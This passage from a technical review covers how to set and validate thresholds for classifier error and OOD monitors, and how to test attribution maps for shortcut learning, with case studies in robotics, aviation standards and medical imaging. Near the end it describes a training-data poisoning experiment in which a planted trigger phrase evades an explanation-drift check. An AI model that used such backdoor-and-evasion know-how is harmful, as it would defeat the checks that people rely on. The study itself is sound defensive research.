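The AUROC is 0.848 in every row, because only the threshold differs. The other threats included strongly altered images that the classifier still labelled correctly. These had high monitor scores, so the search raised the threshold to avoid rejecting them, and the monitor then missed many of the attacks. The example is extreme, since Dang and colleagues picked it for the large differences between its rows. Their overall conclusions rest on statistical tests of which method did better across 216 combinations of monitor and threat.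 These tests establish a consistent order but not the size of the differences.

They also tested the 95% rule, applied here to correct outputs. It gave worse recall, F1 and g-mean than a threshold chosen by g-mean, whichever tuning data they used. It produced fewer false alarms, as expected, because the rule fixes them at 5%.

### Automating the search

*Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that carries out this kind of search for 19 monitors. The user supplies a trained network and its familiar data, and can also state an objective, such as detecting as many blurry images as possible while still accepting at least 70% of familiar ones. The tool then tries different thresholds and other settings by picking them at random, working through a regular grid, or repeatedly adjusting them in whichever direction improves the result. It makes its own altered images, such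 as noisy or high-contrast ones, and tests the finished monitor on data it did not use in the search.

A user can also name several kinds of unfamiliar input. The tool then tries different sets of weights for them, finds the best monitor for each set, and lets the user choose among these monitors. If the user states no objective, the tool only compares the monitors by AUROC and sets no threshold.

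No monitor was best for every kind of altered image. On a small network trained on handwritten digits, the GradNorm score had the highest AUROC for noisy images, at 0.89. Its AUROC for images with inverted colours was 0, meaning that it rated every inverted image as more familiar than every ordinary one. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.66 on noisy images and 1.00 on inverted ones. The tool can therefore find a good monitor for a stated threat, but someone still has to choose the threat, and the results of Dang and colleagues suggest that a long list of possible threats is much less useful than the right one. The tool's built-in objectives also concern unfamiliar inputs, not the classifier's errors.

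### Chow's rule

Chow's rule sets the threshold from costs, without a search. If p is the probability that the classifier's label is correct, accepting the output costs (1 − p)C on average and rejecting it costs k. Rejection is cheaper when

p < 1 − k/C

If an accepted error is ten times as harmful as a rejection, the monitor should reject every output whose probability of being correct is below 0.9. If it is a hundred times as harmful, the threshold is 0.99.

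The rule gives the lowest possible average cost, but only if p is right. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that nobody knows the exact probabilities in practice. Monitors usually use the classifier's top probability instead, which is often too high. If the classifier reports 0.9 for outputs that are right only 80% of the time, the monitor accepts them at an average cost of 2, when rejecting them would cost 1. Calibration hardly changes the ranking, but it matters here because it determines where 0.9 falls in the ranking.

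The probabilities need to be accurate only near the rejection threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a two-class problem with a threshold of 0.8, where the decision is the same whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Developers can therefore focus on checking calibration near the threshold.

*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* proves that no fixed threshold on the top probability is reliable when new classes occur, because the classifier divides all the probability between the classes it knows. Suppose a classifier knows only cats and dogs, and an unclear picture has a 9% chance of showing a cat, a 1% chance of showing a dog and a 90% chance of showing a fox. Even a classifier perfectly calibrated on cats and dogs would report 0.9 for "cat".

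The costs can also be hard to specify. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* gives the example of assigning a cost to the disengagement of a car's autopilot. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes an alternative from 2005 that doesn't require a rejection cost and instead maximizes coverage within a limit on selective risk.

### Thresholds with a statistical bound

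If the threshold is set where the error rate on a labelled sample just meets such a limit, the true error rate may still exceed it, because the sample may contain unusually few errors. For example, if 2 of 100 accepted outputs are wrong, the measured rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 6%.

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, measured how often the true error rate exceeds the chosen limit. In simulations with 200 labelled examples and a limit of 5%, it did so in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were. Under various limits, it did so in 20% to 68% of trials with detectors of unusual machine sounds and in 34% to 52% with a detector of AI-generated images.

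The remedy is to compare the limit with an upper bound on the true error rate. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* does this with an algorithm called SGR ("selection with guaranteed risk"):

1. Sort the labelled outputs by confidence and try a threshold in the middle.
2. Count the accepted outputs and the errors among them.
3. Calculate the highest true error rate that could plausibly have produced so few errors.
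4. If this bound is below the limit, try accepting more outputs. Otherwise, try accepting fewer.
5. Repeat, halving the range each time.

Each attempt adds another chance of a lucky sample, so the algorithm tightens the bound according to the number of steps, which is 13 for 5,000 outputs. The table gives results for a CIFAR-10 classifier with about 93.5% accuracy, using roughly 5,000 labelled images and bounds meant to hold with 99.9% probability.

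| Limit on error rate | Error rate on new test images | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| 2% | 1.49% | 84.7% |
| 3% | 2.61% | 89.7% |
| 5% | 4.86% | 96.0% |

With fewer labels, meeting the bound requires rejecting more inputs. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) tested a limit of 5% on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92.9% accuracy. The table shows the share of test images accepted. The distance score is a simple one that measures the distance to the average features of the predicted class.

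| Score | 250 labelled images | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 70.8% | 80.4% | 84.8% |
| Entropy | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| MSP, entropy and distance combined | none | 67.7% | 80.6% |
| Distance | none | none | 62.0% |

"None" means that no threshold had a bound below 5%, so the monitor had to reject everything. A score that ranks errors poorly leaves more errors among the accepted outputs, and those errors also raise the bound. With 1,000 labels, 2.05% of the outputs accepted using entropy were wrong, far below the 5% allowed. Gogulapati wanted one guarantee to cover all 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size, which made each bound very conservative. The conservative bounds and the smaller sample probably explain most of the difference from the 96% coverage in the earlier experiment. The results come from a single trained network.

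At least 59 accepted outputs must be labelled, with no errors among them, to show with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below 5%. A limit of 1% requires 299. These figures apply to one threshold fixed in advance. Zhou and Wang searched over 200 thresholds with 90% confidence, and needed 149 accepted outputs without an error for a limit of 5%. Hoeffding's bound, a cruder formula, would have required 1,520, so the choice of formula can determine whether a monitor accepts any outputs.

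### When the inputs change

These thresholds depend on the data used to set them. A 95% rule accepts 95% of inputs only while conditions stay the same. In the runway tests, the image check rejected every image under some kinds of corruption.

More ordinary changes, such as a new task, can also raise the false alarm rate. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested monitors for robots, with thresholds chosen to give a 5% false alarm rate on validation data. A monitor that used the robot model's internal features averaged a 26.5% false alarm rate on tasks it had not been tuned on.

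A statistical bound does not protect against this, because it assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Zhou and Wang simulated six groups of inputs that differed in difficulty and set thresholds with an exact bound that should fail in at most 10% of trials. In one version the labelled data came from all six groups, and in the other the labelled data came from three groups and the test data from the remaining three.

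| Limit on error rate | Limit exceeded, same groups | Limit exceeded, new groups |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 11% |
| 10% | 0% | 27% |
| 20% | 1% | 30% |

Whether the bound failed depended on which groups were in the test data. For the detector of AI-generated images, with a limit of 20%, Zhou and Wang calibrated on pictures from four image generators and tested on three others. The bound never failed when the test included at most one of the three hardest generators, but it failed in 21% of trials with two of them and in every trial with all three.

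Another option is to set a threshold for each group and use the strictest. In the simulation, this reduced failures to between 0% and 7%, but with a limit of 10% the share of inputs accepted fell from 62% to 2%. This method still gives no guarantee for groups missing from the labelled data.

The most reliable remedy is to label outputs from the new conditions and set the threshold again, which requires at least the sample sizes above. If the developer knows how the mix of inputs has changed, they can reuse old labels through importance weighting, though this cannot make up for conditions missing from the old data. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) uses this weighting to extend risk bounds, but notes that large weights may require larger samples.

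A developer can limit false alarms without labels. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) estimates what fraction of live inputs are unfamiliar, then uses the scores of the live inputs to reset the threshold. If 10% are unfamiliar and the monitor may reject 5% of the familiar ones, it can reject 4.5% of all inputs. Even if every rejected input were familiar, that would be only 5% of the familiar inputs. But this does not limit the number of errors the monitor accepts, which nobody can count without labels.

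Updating the score itself on live data is riskier. Some detectors add inputs that look unfamiliar to a stored collection and compare later inputs with it. Familiar inputs added by mistake make later inputs like them look unfamiliar. In the same paper, detectors without a strict test for adding inputs ended up with an AUROC up to 0.163 lower than the same detector without updates.

### The comparisons a monitor should win

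Once the threshold is fixed, the monitor should cost less than using no monitor, rejecting every input, or rejecting the same share of inputs at random. The table adds random rejection to the earlier cost comparison for a monitor with 70% recall and a 10% false alarm rate, with costs given per 1,000 inputs.

| | Classifier with 95% accuracy | Classifier with 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 280 | 136 |
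| No monitor | 500 | 100 |
| Reject everything | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reject the same share at random | 565 | 195 |

With the more accurate classifier, the monitor easily beats random rejection but is still worse than using no monitor. Beating random rejection shows only that the score contains some information about errors.

The cost of random rejection is always a weighted average of the costs of using no monitor and of rejecting everything, so a monitor that beats both must also beat random rejection at the same rate. At 95% accuracy, for example, the monitor rejects 13% of inputs, so random rejection costs 0.87 × 500 + 0.13 × 1,000 = 565. The comparison with random rejection is most useful when the costs are unknown, because it then only requires recall to be higher than the false alarm rate.

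### Good detection, no benefit

RESCUE shows how far a monitor's detection results can diverge from its practical value. It concerns robots rather than classifiers. The monitored models use camera images and a written instruction to control a robot arm in simulation. When a monitor raised an alarm, the system stopped the attempt, reset the scene and started again.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues evaluated five monitors under up to four conditions each, for 15 combinations. They applied five common criteria to each combination, including three versions of the AUROC and a check of whether alarms came early enough. The monitors passed 61 of these 75 tests. But they passed none of the 15 tests of whether acting on the alarms lowered the cost of completing a task, compared with never intervening.

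The reason is mostly arithmetic. Let p be the share of attempts that fail, d the share of failures that the monitor detects, s the average saving from stopping a detected failure early, and x the extra cost of a false alarm. The monitor pays for itself only if its false alarm rate is below

f* = (p / (1 − p)) × (d × s / x)

The break-even condition for a robot monitor has the same form as the one for classifiers. In one test setting, the robot failed in 13.7% of attempts, and a monitor that looked for lack of progress detected 87.9% of the failures. Stopping a failure early saved only 0.09 resets, because the alarm usually came more than halfway through the attempt. A false alarm added 1.24 resets, because it discarded an attempt that would have succeeded. To break even, the monitor needed a false alarm rate of at most 1.0%, but its actual rate was 7.25%. Even a monitor that detected every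 failure at the first step would have needed a rate of at most about 3%.

The AUROC figures were also misleading because every failure was a timeout after 220 steps, which made failed attempts always longer than successful ones. A score that only counted steps had an AUROC of 1. In a comparison limited to the early part of each attempt, the progress monitor's AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

Choosing better thresholds did not make the monitors useful. The researchers searched for the threshold with the lowest penalty in each of eight combinations of monitor and response. In five of them, the chosen threshold produced no alarms on the test data, which amounts to having no monitor. Responding to alarms with a short recovery movement instead of a reset helped more, reducing the extra penalty by a factor of 3 to 13, but no monitor clearly beat never intervening in the main conditions.

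The monitors passed 5 of the 15 tests against random alarms, so that comparison would have made them look better. But a version of the progress monitor with its score deliberately reversed passed all four of its tests against random alarms. This can happen here because the loss from an alarm also depends on when it comes.

Robot monitors could still be useful where failures do more harm or happen more often. A failure in this simulation wasted time but broke nothing, so preventing one gained little. If a missed failure could damage the robot or injure someone, s would be much larger, and a monitor could raise many more false alarms and still be worth using. Failures were also fairly rare in the main conditions. With a deliberately weakened robot model that failed in 34% of attempts, one monitor lowered the cost slightly in some evaluations.

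### What standards require

Published aviation guidance gives few numerical pass marks for monitors. In a joint report, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, and the company Daedalean treat OOD detectors as statistical tests that provide evidence but cannot give a definitive yes or no. They describe the detectors by two error rates, one for familiar inputs flagged as unfamiliar and one for unfamiliar inputs accepted as familiar, but the report's general discussion sets no limit on either. In 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, but its summary of the proposal gives no figures for monitors.

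ED-324, an industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, is also unfinished. EUROCAE's *wg 114*, the page of the European working group writing it, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

Principles from other industries are similarly general. *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) lists five principles that major companies agreed on in a French research programme. The principles include no numbers. For example, a monitor should detect all anomalies while minimizing false alarms, and it should not share a cause of failure with the model it monitors.

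The same paper reports an independent test of monitors for a system that inspects car welds. The monitors detected 90% to 100% of badly blurred or badly lit images, but 21% to 32% of their alarms were false. Kaakai and Raffi call the recall good or very good and the false alarms too frequent, but without a required level for each, these judgements don't establish whether the monitors were ready to use. The test also did not measure whether the monitors caught the inspection system's errors.

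Developers therefore have to derive the required figures from the safety analysis of their own system. If that analysis allows one accepted error per 1,000 inputs and the classifier is 95% accurate, the monitor has to reject 49 of every 50 errors, a recall of 98%. To demonstrate this with 95% confidence, it would have to reject all of 149 errors in a test, and finding that many would take about 3,000 labelled inputs. The acceptable false alarm rate depends on how much availability the system can lose. If it can lose 5% of all inputs to false alarms, the monitor must reject fewer than about 5.3% of the correctly classified ones. The monitor is not ready until it has a threshold that meets both limits.

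## Checking which input regions the model relies on

A classifier can get the right label from the wrong part of a picture. If nearly every training photo of a cow shows grass, a network may learn to recognise the grass. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut. The network will still be accurate and confident on test photos with the same bias, and those photos will resemble its training data, so neither a confidence score nor a distance score gives a monitor a basis for rejecting them. The shortcut causes errors once the cue and the class stop appearing together.

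In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, using the same kind of data as several earlier papers. The 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, while the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore helped to predict the disease. The networks did well on new images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain.

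To find the cues, DeGrave and colleagues used attribution maps, which score how much each part of an input contributes to the model's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the image edges and the markers that label the left or right side of the body. The style of these markers differed between the two sources. When the researchers swapped markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 shifted towards the class that usually had the new marker. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect.

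Testing a model's accuracy at a new hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. For example, the networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, and either might be linked to the disease in both places. Checking which regions a model relies on can expose some of the shortcuts that accuracy tests miss.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, short for "gradient-weighted class activation mapping", is a widely used way to make attribution maps for convolutional networks. The last convolutional layer of such a network produces a stack of small grids called channels. Each channel responds to a particular pattern, and each cell in the grid corresponds to an area of the picture. The method has five steps:

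1. Run the classifier and record the activation in every cell of every channel.
2. Choose a class and compute the gradient of its logit with respect to each activation. This is the rate at which the logit would change if the activation rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients within each channel to get the channel's weight.
4. Multiply each channel by its weight, add the channels together and replace negative values with zero.
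5. Stretch the resulting grid to the size of the picture.

For a class with logit y and a channel k with activations A_k in Z cells, the formulas are

α_k = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂A_k, summed over the cells

map = max(0, Σ α_k A_k), summed over the channels

Suppose there are two channels of 2 by 2 cells. The gradients in the first channel are 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, so its weight is 0.5. Those in the second are −0.2, −0.6, −0.8 and −0.4, so its weight is −0.5.

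| Cell | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Weighted sum | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The top left cell has half of the total attribution. The bottom left cell contains strong evidence against the class but has no attribution, because the fourth step removes negative values. A blank area on a Grad-CAM map may therefore have influenced the output.

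The maps are also coarse. One brain-scan classifier produces an 8-by-8 map for a picture of 299 by 299 pixels, so each cell is about 37 pixels wide. Stretching the map to fit the picture makes it look smooth but adds no detail, so a marker 15 pixels wide would blend into its surroundings. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Grad-CAM consistently highlighted clinically relevant areas of the chest. Finer maps, made from the gradients of individual pixels, also highlighted tubes, heart-monitor wires and written annotations.

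### Occlusion, LIME, SHAP and SMILE

Grad-CAM needs access to the network's internal layers. Other methods change the input and observe the output, so they work with any classifier.

Occlusion is the simplest method. It covers one patch of the image, records how far the probability of the predicted class falls, and repeats this for every patch. An 8-by-8 grid of patches takes 64 extra runs of the classifier. If two patches contain the same cue, covering either one alone may have little effect.

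LIME ("local interpretable model-agnostic explanations") divides the picture into superpixels, which are groups of similar neighbouring pixels, and makes many copies, each with a random set of superpixels hidden. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which superpixels are visible, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. Because the copies are random, running LIME twice on the same picture can give different explanations.

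SHAP ("Shapley additive explanations") uses the Shapley value from game theory, which averages a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added. Suppose a classifier gives a disease a probability of 0.1 with neither the lungs nor the marker visible, 0.3 with only the lungs, 0.5 with only the marker and 0.9 with both. The marker adds 0.4 when added first and 0.6 when added second, so its value is 0.5. The lungs add 0.2 or 0.4, so their value is 0.3. The two values add up to the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9. With 50 superpixels there are about 10¹⁵ combinations of visible and hidden superpixels, so in practice SHAP estimates the values.

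SMILE ("statistical model-agnostic interpretability with local explanations") is a version of LIME that uses the statistical distances from SafeML, as Arshadizadeh and colleagues note. Aslansefat, Hashemian and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining black boxes with a SMILE*, describe the following steps for images:

1. Divide the picture into superpixels and make copies with random ones removed.
2. Run the classifier on every copy.
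3. Measure the statistical distance between each copy and the original, for example with the Wasserstein distance.
4. Convert each distance WD into a weight, w = exp(−WD² / σ²), where σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
5. Fit a weighted linear model and select the superpixels with the highest coefficients.

With σ = 2, a copy at distance 1 has weight 0.78, and one at distance 4 has weight 0.02. LIME instead compares the lists of superpixels present, so it ignores what the removed areas looked like. SMILE takes more computation than LIME. For tabular data, SMILE also draws extra random samples around the original input and around each altered copy, and compares these groups rather than single points.

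Aslansefat and colleagues tested the methods on a model designed to make explanations point to an irrelevant feature. That feature received 99.6% of the total attribution from LIME, 32.1% from SMILE and 24.9% from SHAP. SMILE was therefore much more robust than LIME in this test, but slightly less robust than SHAP.

They also judged explanations by whether they matched human intuition. On a photo of a dog, SMILE highlighted the dog and left out the background, while LIME included irrelevant areas. Human intuition is a doubtful standard for finding shortcuts, because if a classifier relies on the grass behind a dog, a correct explanation should highlight the grass.

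### Turning a map into a test

A map becomes easier to test when someone has marked the region that ought to matter, such as the outline of a tumour. The first measure is the share of attribution inside that region:

share = attribution inside the region / total attribution

If the region in the earlier example is the top left cell, its share is 2 / 4, or 50%. It covers 25% of the picture, so it has twice the attribution that an even spread would give it. This comparison is needed because a large region could get a high share simply because of its size.

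The second step is to mask the region, then mask the background instead, and compare how far the classifier's confidence falls in each case. The table shows invented results for four classifiers that give a tumour scan the same confidence before masking.

| The classifier relies on | Nothing masked | Tumour masked | Background masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tumour | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| The background | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.30 |
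| Either one | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Both together | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

All four classifiers could have the same share of attribution inside the tumour. The second is the clearest concern, because it still reports a tumour after the tumour is removed. A developer who masks only the background could easily miss the third, because the small fall in confidence makes the background look unimportant.

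The mask itself can lower the confidence, because a black rectangle in a brain scan is an unfamiliar input. Filling the area with blurred or ordinary tissue reduces this problem, and masking random areas of the same size provides a baseline. DeGrave and colleagues swapped random patches as a similar baseline.

Some cues are spread across too much of the image for this test to isolate. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network to recognise which hospital system an X-ray came from. They divided 100 X-rays from one hospital into 49 areas each. On average, about 36 of the 49 areas were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% probability, so masking the marker in the corner would have left the network with many other clues.

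Masking can also test the attribution maps. A deletion test removes pixels in order of attribution, from highest to lowest, and tracks the classifier's confidence. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the original pixels back in the same order. If a map ranks the pixels well, confidence falls quickly during deletion and rises quickly during insertion.

*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) applied these tests to Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ on 200 images of hand signs. The first two measures are areas under the confidence curves, and the third is the drop in confidence when the input contains only the regions the map highlights.

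| Measure | Better | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Lower | 0.081 | 0.110 |
| Insertion | Higher | 0.888 | 0.774 |
| Fall in confidence | Lower | 53.7% | 97.4% |

The Grad-CAM++ maps focused more tightly on the fingers and looked more precise, but they left out parts of the picture that the classifier used. The third measure exaggerates the difference because a broader map leaves more of the picture visible. In *AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of leaf diseases, Grad-CAM also did better on this measure, with a fall of 41.5% compared with 61.6% for the other method.

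### Why overlap does not prove reliance

An attribution map can highlight a region because it is bright or has sharp edges. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this by adding a translucent watermark to photos of cats and dogs. In one training set, the watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped predict the class. In another, it appeared on half of each, so it was useless for prediction. A third set had no watermarks.

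The networks trained on the first set used the watermark. Their AUROC for telling cats from dogs was 0.92 on similar images but fell to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the class. If attribution maps measured reliance, the maps for these networks should have assigned far more attribution to the watermark than the maps for the other networks did.

These networks gave the watermarked area only slightly more attribution than the networks for which the watermark was useless. In all three groups, the area had roughly twice the average attribution when the watermark was present and about average attribution when it was absent. The table shows how much of the variation in the area's attribution each factor explained.

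| Attribution method | Watermark present in the test image | Watermark useful in training |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 64% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 2% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, ε version | 67% | 3% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, αβ version | 54% | 3% |

The last column compares networks trained with a useful watermark to those trained with a useless one. Attribution to the watermark was highest in networks trained without any watermark. A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the classifier, produced similar maps.

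The study did not include Grad-CAM, so its figures may not apply to that method. But the same problem could make a map look reassuring, because a tumour is often one of the brightest objects in a scan, and a method that favours bright objects will highlight the tumour whether or not the classifier uses it.

Saliency maps can also miss a shortcut. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers planted a patch in the training images. The classifier learned to rely on the patch, and it then often labelled sheep without the patch as cows. Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep because these images did not contain the patch. The researchers found the patch by tracing the prediction back to regions of the training images.

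It is hard to tell a pattern from a coincidence by looking at attribution maps one at a time. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides every image into blocks, ranks them by attribution, and combines the rankings over a whole dataset. It uses statistical tests to compare these rankings between models. This can show that a corner of the image consistently ranks higher for one model than for another, but you would still need to mask or swap the corner to show that it affects the output.

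### Tests that randomise the model

A map that explains a trained network should change when the network loses what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps do this by replacing the network's weights with random values, working back from the output towards the input. After each step, they made a new map and compared it with the original. In a second test, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

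Maps based on plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, and from its combination with Grad-CAM hardly changed, even when the weights were random. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, so a developer could have mistaken them for a good explanation even though the network had learned nothing.

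The results for some other methods depended on how the researchers compared the maps. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after they randomised several layers. But the signs of the values had changed, so areas that had counted for the class might now count against it. A map that shows only the size of each value would hide this change.

Later studies have largely supported Grad-CAM's result. *FedXCrop* (2026) tested a crop-disease classifier on 40 images. The table shows the correlation between the original maps and those made after randomising part of the network. A value near zero means the map depends on the weights. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of an image.

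| Part of the network with random weights | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Final classification layer | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Also the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Also the four blocks before it | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

With a random final layer, the classifier's outputs were meaningless, but the SmoothGrad maps changed little, so the paper concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails the test. Variants of Grad-CAM can also differ from the original. In *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), the correlation was 0.683 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.487 for XGrad-CAM, both higher than for most of the gradient-based methods tested.

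Comparing maps before and after randomisation can be misleading. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) points out that coarse maps tend to look alike before and after randomisation because they have so few cells. *Playing the network backward* (2026) avoids a common measure of image similarity because the measure can stay high even when the network's weights are random. It also notes that a map can be sensitive to the weights without being faithful to what the network computes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise treats passing the randomisation tests as necessary but not sufficient.

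*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports that using a larger network does not reliably solve the problem either. Developers therefore need to test the map method on their own network, and then test any cue the maps suggest by masking or swapping it.

### A brain-tumour system with maps and monitors

Gupta and Monga (2026), in *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification*, combined Grad-CAM with several of the monitor scores described earlier. Their classifier sorts scans into three tumour types and no tumour. They used 12,064 images, 2,414 of them for testing, and it classified 96.73% of the test images correctly.

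The system first rejects colour pictures, since MRI scans are grey. It then rejects an input if any of three conditions holds:

- the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is above 80
- the MSP is below 0.80
- the entropy is above 1.0

If an input passes, the system shows the predicted class with a Grad-CAM map for a clinician to inspect. The system does not use the map to decide whether to reject an input.

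The entropy check seems to add nothing. With four classes and an MSP of at least 0.80, entropy can be at most 0.72, assuming the usual natural logarithm, so any input that fails the entropy check will already have failed the confidence check.

Gupta and Monga tested the rejection stages on 50 MRI scans and 50 other images, such as photographs and X-rays.

| Check | Other images rejected | MRI scans rejected |
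|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100% | 6% |
| Distance, MSP and entropy | 98% | 2% |
| Both stages | 100% | 2% |

They report a combined accuracy of 99%, but the last row does not fit the system they describe. If the colour check rejects 6% of MRI scans and the second stage receives only the rest, the two stages together must reject at least 6%, so the combined accuracy would be at most 97%. The test was also small and fairly easy. Even with no misses among 50 unfamiliar images, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 6%, and the test included no CT scans, ultrasound images or damaged MRI scans.

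The paper does not report how many of the classifier's errors the checks rejected. The classifier mislabelled about 79 test images, and in 32 of these it confused two kinds of tumour, glioma and meningioma. A Grad-CAM map would probably not reveal such an error, because it could highlight the tumour correctly while the label was wrong.

Gupta and Monga judged, only by eye, that the maps matched the expected tumour locations in all three tumour classes. They acknowledge that this check does not prove the maps are faithful or rule out shortcuts. They plan to add deletion and insertion tests, masking, and comparisons with regions marked by radiologists. The dataset also has no patient identifiers, so scans of one patient may appear in both the training and test sets. If they do, the classifier could have recognised features of individual patients, and the reported accuracy would be too high.

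### Locating the cause of an OOD alarm

Grad-CAM can also show which parts of the input raised a monitor's OOD score, if that score replaces the class logit in the formula. *InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) used this method to help a robot recover from unfamiliar situations, though the robot's network chooses movements from camera images rather than classifying them.

They retrained the network to represent each image as a set of bell-shaped distributions and to keep these close to a standard one, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The OOD score is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distributions are from the standard. For a single distribution with a variance of 1, the score is half the squared mean, so a mean of 0.5 gives 0.125 and a mean of 3 gives 4.5. The weight of each channel in the map is then

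α_k = (1/N) Σ ∂KL/∂A_k, summed over the cells

where N is a constant that normalises the weights. When the score exceeds its threshold, the system divides the map into left, centre and right, and adds up the values in each part. If the suspicious area is on the right, the robot turns left, and if it is on the left, the robot turns right. Otherwise it retraces its recent movements. After a set number of failed attempts, it asks for human help.

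In example images, the map highlighted a leg and a door that had caused the alarms. A robot using this system completed a difficult 300-metre route through indoor and outdoor areas without human intervention. This shows how a monitor can help choose the fallback as well as trigger it, although one successful route isn't enough to determine how much the map contributed.

InFeR requires retraining the network, but its mapping step does not. A developer could apply that step to the energy score or the Mahalanobis distance of an existing convolutional classifier, since both have gradients. The map would show which area of the input raised the score, but not whether the classifier's output was wrong.

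### Tracking explanations over time

Explanations can also change when a developer retrains a model. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) tracked these changes in text classifiers, along with measures of confidence. The main classifier predicts from a Telegram message's text whether people will forward it widely. The messages came from 11 channels that report on war.

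They summarise a model's explanations as a list φ of how much weight it gives each text feature, and compare this with a reference list φ₀:

S = 1 − cos(φ, φ₀)

The cosine is 1 when the two lists are proportional, so S is 0 if the relative weights have not changed. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25 and S is 0.04. They treat an S above 0.20 as a failure.

They trained one classifier on 4,000 January messages and ran it on messages from later months. The table shows its true error rate and its mean non-conformity score, which here is 1 minus the MSP.

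| Month | True error | Mean non-conformity | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.134 | 0.212 | 0.128 |
| February | 0.240 | 0.232 | 0.128 |
| March | 0.275 | 0.247 | 0.128 |
| April | 0.309 | 0.242 | 0.128 |
| May | 0.346 | 0.242 | 0.128 |

The error rate rose by 21 percentage points, while the mean non-conformity score rose by only 3. Between March and May, the score fell slightly as errors became more common. An operator who used average confidence to estimate the error rate would have expected about 24% in May, but the actual rate was 35%.

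The explanation measure, S, did not help because it compares the model's weights with a reference, and the model had not changed. S did rise when there was less training data, from 0.128 with 4,000 messages to 0.33 with 300. Shakhovska and colleagues see this as evidence that explanations and predictions need separate checks. When they used both kinds of measure to predict the true error across many conditions, adding S raised the share of variation explained from 0.57 to 0.67 on Reddit posts, but only from 0.748 to 0.755 on Telegram messages.

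S was more informative when an attacker had tampered with the training data. The researchers added a rare phrase to some widely forwarded messages so that the classifier would learn it as a shortcut. They then added the phrase to rarely forwarded messages.

| Share of widely forwarded training messages with the phrase | Attack success | Accuracy on validation data | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28% | 73% | 0.098 |
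| 35% | 77% | 79% | 0.120 |
| 80% | 88% | 89% | 0.177 |

Accuracy rose because the validation messages contained the same shortcut. S rose with the success of the attack, but it never reached the limit of 0.20, so the check would not have raised an alarm. A developer would have needed a lower limit or a comparison with earlier versions of the model.

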